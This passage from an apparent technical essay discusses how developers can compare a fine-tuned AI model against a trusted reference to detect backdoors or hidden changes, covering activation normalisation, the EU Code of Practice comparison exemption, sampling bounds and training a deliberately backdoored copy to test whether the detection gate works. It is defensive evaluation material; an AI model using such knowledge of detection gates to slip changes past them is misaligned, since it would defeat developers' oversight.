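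Normalising the activations can remove this effect. A developer can divide each model's activations by their average length on ordinary text before applying the dictionary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* similarly rescales directions to a common length before translating them into words, so that their size doesn't affect the result.

Scaling every activation to the same length can create a new error by making an unchanged component appear to change. For example, an activation with two components, 3 and 4, has a length of 5. If the first component rises to 12, the length becomes about 12.6, and the second component appears to fall from 0.80 to 0.32 after normalisation. Scaling all of a model's activations by a single factor avoids most of this distortion. The developer should also record each model's factor, because an unusually large change in scale may be worth investigating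 in itself.

Normalising the size doesn't correct a change of direction. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without changing how the model works in any important way. With a fixed dictionary, many features might then seem to rise or fall together. Control checkpoints would help show whether ordinary fine-tuning causes such a rotation.

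### How can a reference earn trust?

No developer has fully inspected the internals of a large model, so none can establish that a reference model is free of problems. The methods in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* all assume that the original model was harmless before someone added a backdoor. Medical researchers make a similar assumption about established treatments, but they expect evidence for it. According to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, comparing two experimental therapies usually adds little knowledge when both lack good evidence.

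European rules take a similar approach. The European code requires independent outside evaluation unless the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the comparison must be with a model already shown to comply with the code. This condition protects against drift only if the reference model passed its own assessment rather than relying on the same exemption.

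A record of safe use also provides some evidence. If a developer examines $n$ randomly chosen conversations and finds no example of a problem, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For a million conversations, this is three per million, so a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still cause the problem 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes reviewers would recognise the problem, and it doesn't cover uses that weren't in the sample. An older model has the advantage of a longer record, but its developer may have tested it with weaker tools, so the developer should repeat the inspection when better ones are available.

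Comparing the candidate with several references helps if the references are unlikely to all share its faults. Suppose each of three references has a 10% chance of sharing a particular problem with the candidate. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three share it is one in a thousand. Models from one company are far from independent, and even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

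The developer also needs to know that the comparison could have detected a problem. *Through the looking glass* explains that a non-inferiority trial can succeed only because it could not detect a difference. European regulators therefore recommend adding a placebo group where possible, to check whether the trial can distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

A developer could run a similar check on its gate by training a copy of the reference on examples of a known problem, mixed with plenty of ordinary data. If the gate doesn't flag the copy, a clean result for the candidate means little. If the gate does flag it, that is evidence that the gate can detect that kind of change. The developer still has to test the reference separately for problems it had from the start.
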